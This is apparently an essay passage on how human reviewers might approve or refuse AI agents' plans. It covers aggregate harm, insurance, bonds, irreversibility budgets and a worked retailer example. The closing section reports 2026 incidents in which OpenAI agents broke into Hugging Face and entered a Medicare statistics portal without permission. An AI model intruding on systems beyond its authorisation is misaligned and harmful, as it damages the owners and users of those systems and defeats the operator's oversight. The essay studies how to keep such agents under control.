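It may be possible to compensate people for the harm from one action but not for the total harm from a series of such actions. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* contrasts an employee's bad email to one customer with a chatbot's bad answer, which may reach thousands. A breach at the Australian prescription service MediSecure, whose attackers were not AI agents, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. The scale of the breach eventually forced the company into administration, according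 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Paying each person even $100 would have cost about $1.29 billion.

The problem is harder to see if many companies share one model. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to AI Central. He was worried about a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once. Suppose such a fault affects 5,000 companies and costs each company's customers $400,000 in total. Each company's reviewer may have been right that the company's insurer could pay that amount. But if the same few insurers cover all 5,000 companies, together they owe $2 billion.

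A running total would deal with part of this. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes giving each tool call by a military agent an irreversibility score from 0 to 1 and adding up the scores. When an agent's total reaches its budget, it must stop until a commander reauthorises it. In Sahoo's worked scenario, eight drones each have a budget of 5, but the group's budget is 25, so the group may have to stop before every drone has used up its own budget. An operator could do the same with money by adding up what its agents might owe and stopping them well before the total reached what the operator could pay.

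Adding up the scores of separate actions works less well when one action changes the effect of another. If a company has two copies of its accounts, deleting either one alone is harmless because the other remains. If two agents each proposed to delete a different copy, each action would score close to zero, but together they would destroy the accounts. A reviewer would notice this only if she considered the two requests together.

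### What a court has that a reviewer lacks

When a judge refuses an injunction because damages would be adequate, the plaintiff can still pursue his lawsuit. He knows about the harm, he has a lawyer who can dispute the defendant's account of it, and if he wins, the court can enforce payment by having the defendant's property seized. That makes the promise of later compensation believable. In plan review, by contrast, there may be nobody to speak for the people the plan could harm, and the process usually ends with approval. If the harm occurs, the victim has to discover it and start a lawsuit himself.

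Most human activity arguably goes ahead without prior approval, and people who are harmed seek compensation afterwards. A delivery company doesn't need a hearing before it sends out its vans, and people injured by its drivers can sue. This works partly because drivers usually have to carry insurance and someone hit by a van knows about it. The comparison supports letting AI agents act alone where there is similar insurance and the people harmed would know.

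A few of a court's devices could supply part of what is missing.

#### A bond posted in advance

In plan review, the operator would post the bond, which would pay for harm the agent caused to outsiders. An independent body would need to hold the money and decide claims, since an operator judging claims against itself would have a reason to reject them.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed two requirements similar to such a bond. One bars people from a risky activity unless they hold a minimum amount of assets, and the other makes them buy liability insurance. Someone with $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, his premium is $5,000, so he faces more of the expected harm when he decides whether to go ahead.

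Both rules can also exclude people who ought to go ahead. Suppose an agent would save a food bank $15,000 worth of staff time, with an expected harm of $10,000. A food bank with only $8,000 could not pay the $10,000 premium for full cover, although the agent would do more good than harm. Shavell concludes that the best amount to require may be less than the whole harm. A bond also doesn't help when money cannot repair the loss or the victim never finds out about it.

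#### The burden of proof

*Winter* puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to stop the action, which is suitable when that person is present and has had some time to gather evidence. In plan review the possible victims are absent, so it makes more sense to put the burden on whoever proposes the action. An agent that says a purchase is refundable would have to attach the seller's refund terms, and one that relies on insurance would have to identify the clause. Without that evidence, the reviewer would treat the harm as irreparable. Reversibility Classes follow a similar rule for unfamiliar tools.

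Requiring evidence gives people more requests to examine. An operator could limit the number by requiring it only above a certain sum, say $500, as long as the running total included the smaller amounts.

#### The harm of refusing

Refusing a plan can also do irreparable harm, and a reviewer should weigh that harm as a judge would. Suppose a pharmacy's agent discovers at midnight that 60 patients have been given tablets of the wrong dose, and proposes to text them. A text cannot be recalled, and on a shared phone it might reveal a diagnosis to a relative. But if the agent waits for a pharmacist to arrive at nine, some patients may already have taken the wrong dose with breakfast. The reviewer should approve a message that says only "Do not take your new tablets until you have called us."

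### An online retailer's plan

An invented example shows how these points fit together. An online kitchenware shop discovers that one of its kettles has a switch that can overheat. The kettle has been on sale for five years and the shop knows of 900 recent buyers. Its agent proposes four steps:

1. refund $40 to each of the 900 buyers;
2. cancel the contract with the kettle's supplier, for which the contract sets a fee of $60,000;
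3. email all 40,000 customers about the fault, with a $10 voucher as an apology;
4. delete order records more than three years old, without a backup, to save $300 a month in storage.

| Step | Could anyone restore the earlier state? | Price if it is a mistake | Who would pay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Partly, if buyers return the money | At most $36,000 | The shop | Approve within a spending limit |
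| Supplier contract | Only if the supplier agrees | $60,000, plus the cost of finding another supplier | The shop | A manager decides |
| Email | No, though a correction could follow | Up to $400,000 in vouchers; more if the email is false | The shop, perhaps without insurance | Warn known buyers now, hold the rest |
| Old records | No | Unknown, and might include injuries | The shop for its own loss; perhaps nobody for the customers' | Refuse until there is a copy |

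The refunds are the clearest case for a compensation test. The shop could not reliably reverse them, so a reviewer who insisted on exact restoration would delay them. But the shop can lose at most $36,000 of its own money, and the buyers gain from a quick payment. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund does not by itself limit the consequences of a mistake. If the agent pays the wrong people and then takes the money back without warning, some of them may be overdrawn, so approval of the refunds should not extend to recovering the money.

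The supplier's contract sets a fee for cancelling, and the shop can pay it. A manager should still decide, because $60,000 is a lot to spend if the fault turns out to have come from the shop's own warehouse. If the supplier depends on the shop for most of its sales, it may also close before anyone discovers the mistake, and the fee would not reopen its factory.

The email combines a safety warning with a voucher. The warning concerns a risk of burns, which money might not fully repair, so waiting could be worse than sending a clumsy message. The voucher involves only money, but the agent may have misunderstood the instructions. If the manager meant it for the 900 buyers, it should have cost at most $9,000, whereas 40,000 vouchers could cost $400,000. The Air Canada case suggests the shop might have to honour them. If the email also wrongly described all of the supplier's products as dangerous,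 the supplier could suffer the kind of loss that Wolf River claims, and a policy with one of Verisk's exclusions might not cover it. The reviewer should send the 900 buyers a plain warning immediately and have someone check the longer email.

Deleting the old records would leave the shop unable to warn some of the people who bought the kettle four or five years ago, and one of them might be burned. The shop might also be unable to prove its losses if it sued the supplier to recover the cost of the refunds. These risks exist even though the deletion looks like the least important step and its expected cost may well be small. Keeping a copy for 90 days would cost at most about $900 and would let the shop restore the records during that time. The exception would be records that the shop must erase by law or at a customer's request, because keeping a copy of those could itself be harmful.

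The order of the steps matters too. If the agent deletes the old records first, its later warning to kettle buyers will be incomplete, and a reviewer who considers each step separately might miss this. She should ask the agent to search the records for kettle buyers before it does anything else.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to a technical report OpenAI published that August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

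A solvent company could pay for the investigation, staff time and repairs that follow such a break-in. If an intruder had copied private data or unpublished models, payment could not undo the copying. The owners of that material might be Hugging Face's users, who would first have to learn of the loss. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agents attacked numerous other platforms, so more than one company might have a claim.

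The July attack led OpenAI to search its records for other misbehaviour by its models, and it found one case in Australia. On 19 June, local time, an agent researching public spending on medicine had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without permission. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted any data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

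OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but OpenAI told the Australian government only on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes this timeline from documents published in parliament. OpenAI sent the notice to an email address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. By then the portal's owner had gone 84 days without knowing that it might have a claim, and it found out only because OpenAI had investigated and told it. The agency later strengthened the portal's security, and a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

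It seems that money could make up for most of the damage. Officials spent time on an investigation and a taskforce, and OpenAI could afford to cover the cost. Nobody can undo an intruder's reading of a list of file names, but the loss from that is probably slight. If the agent had stopped at the portal and asked a reviewer for permission to go in, a reviewer applying a compensation test might well have approved, since the likely harm was small and OpenAI was rich. She should have refused anyway, because the portal had already denied the agent access and neither she nor OpenAI had any right to overrule that denial.
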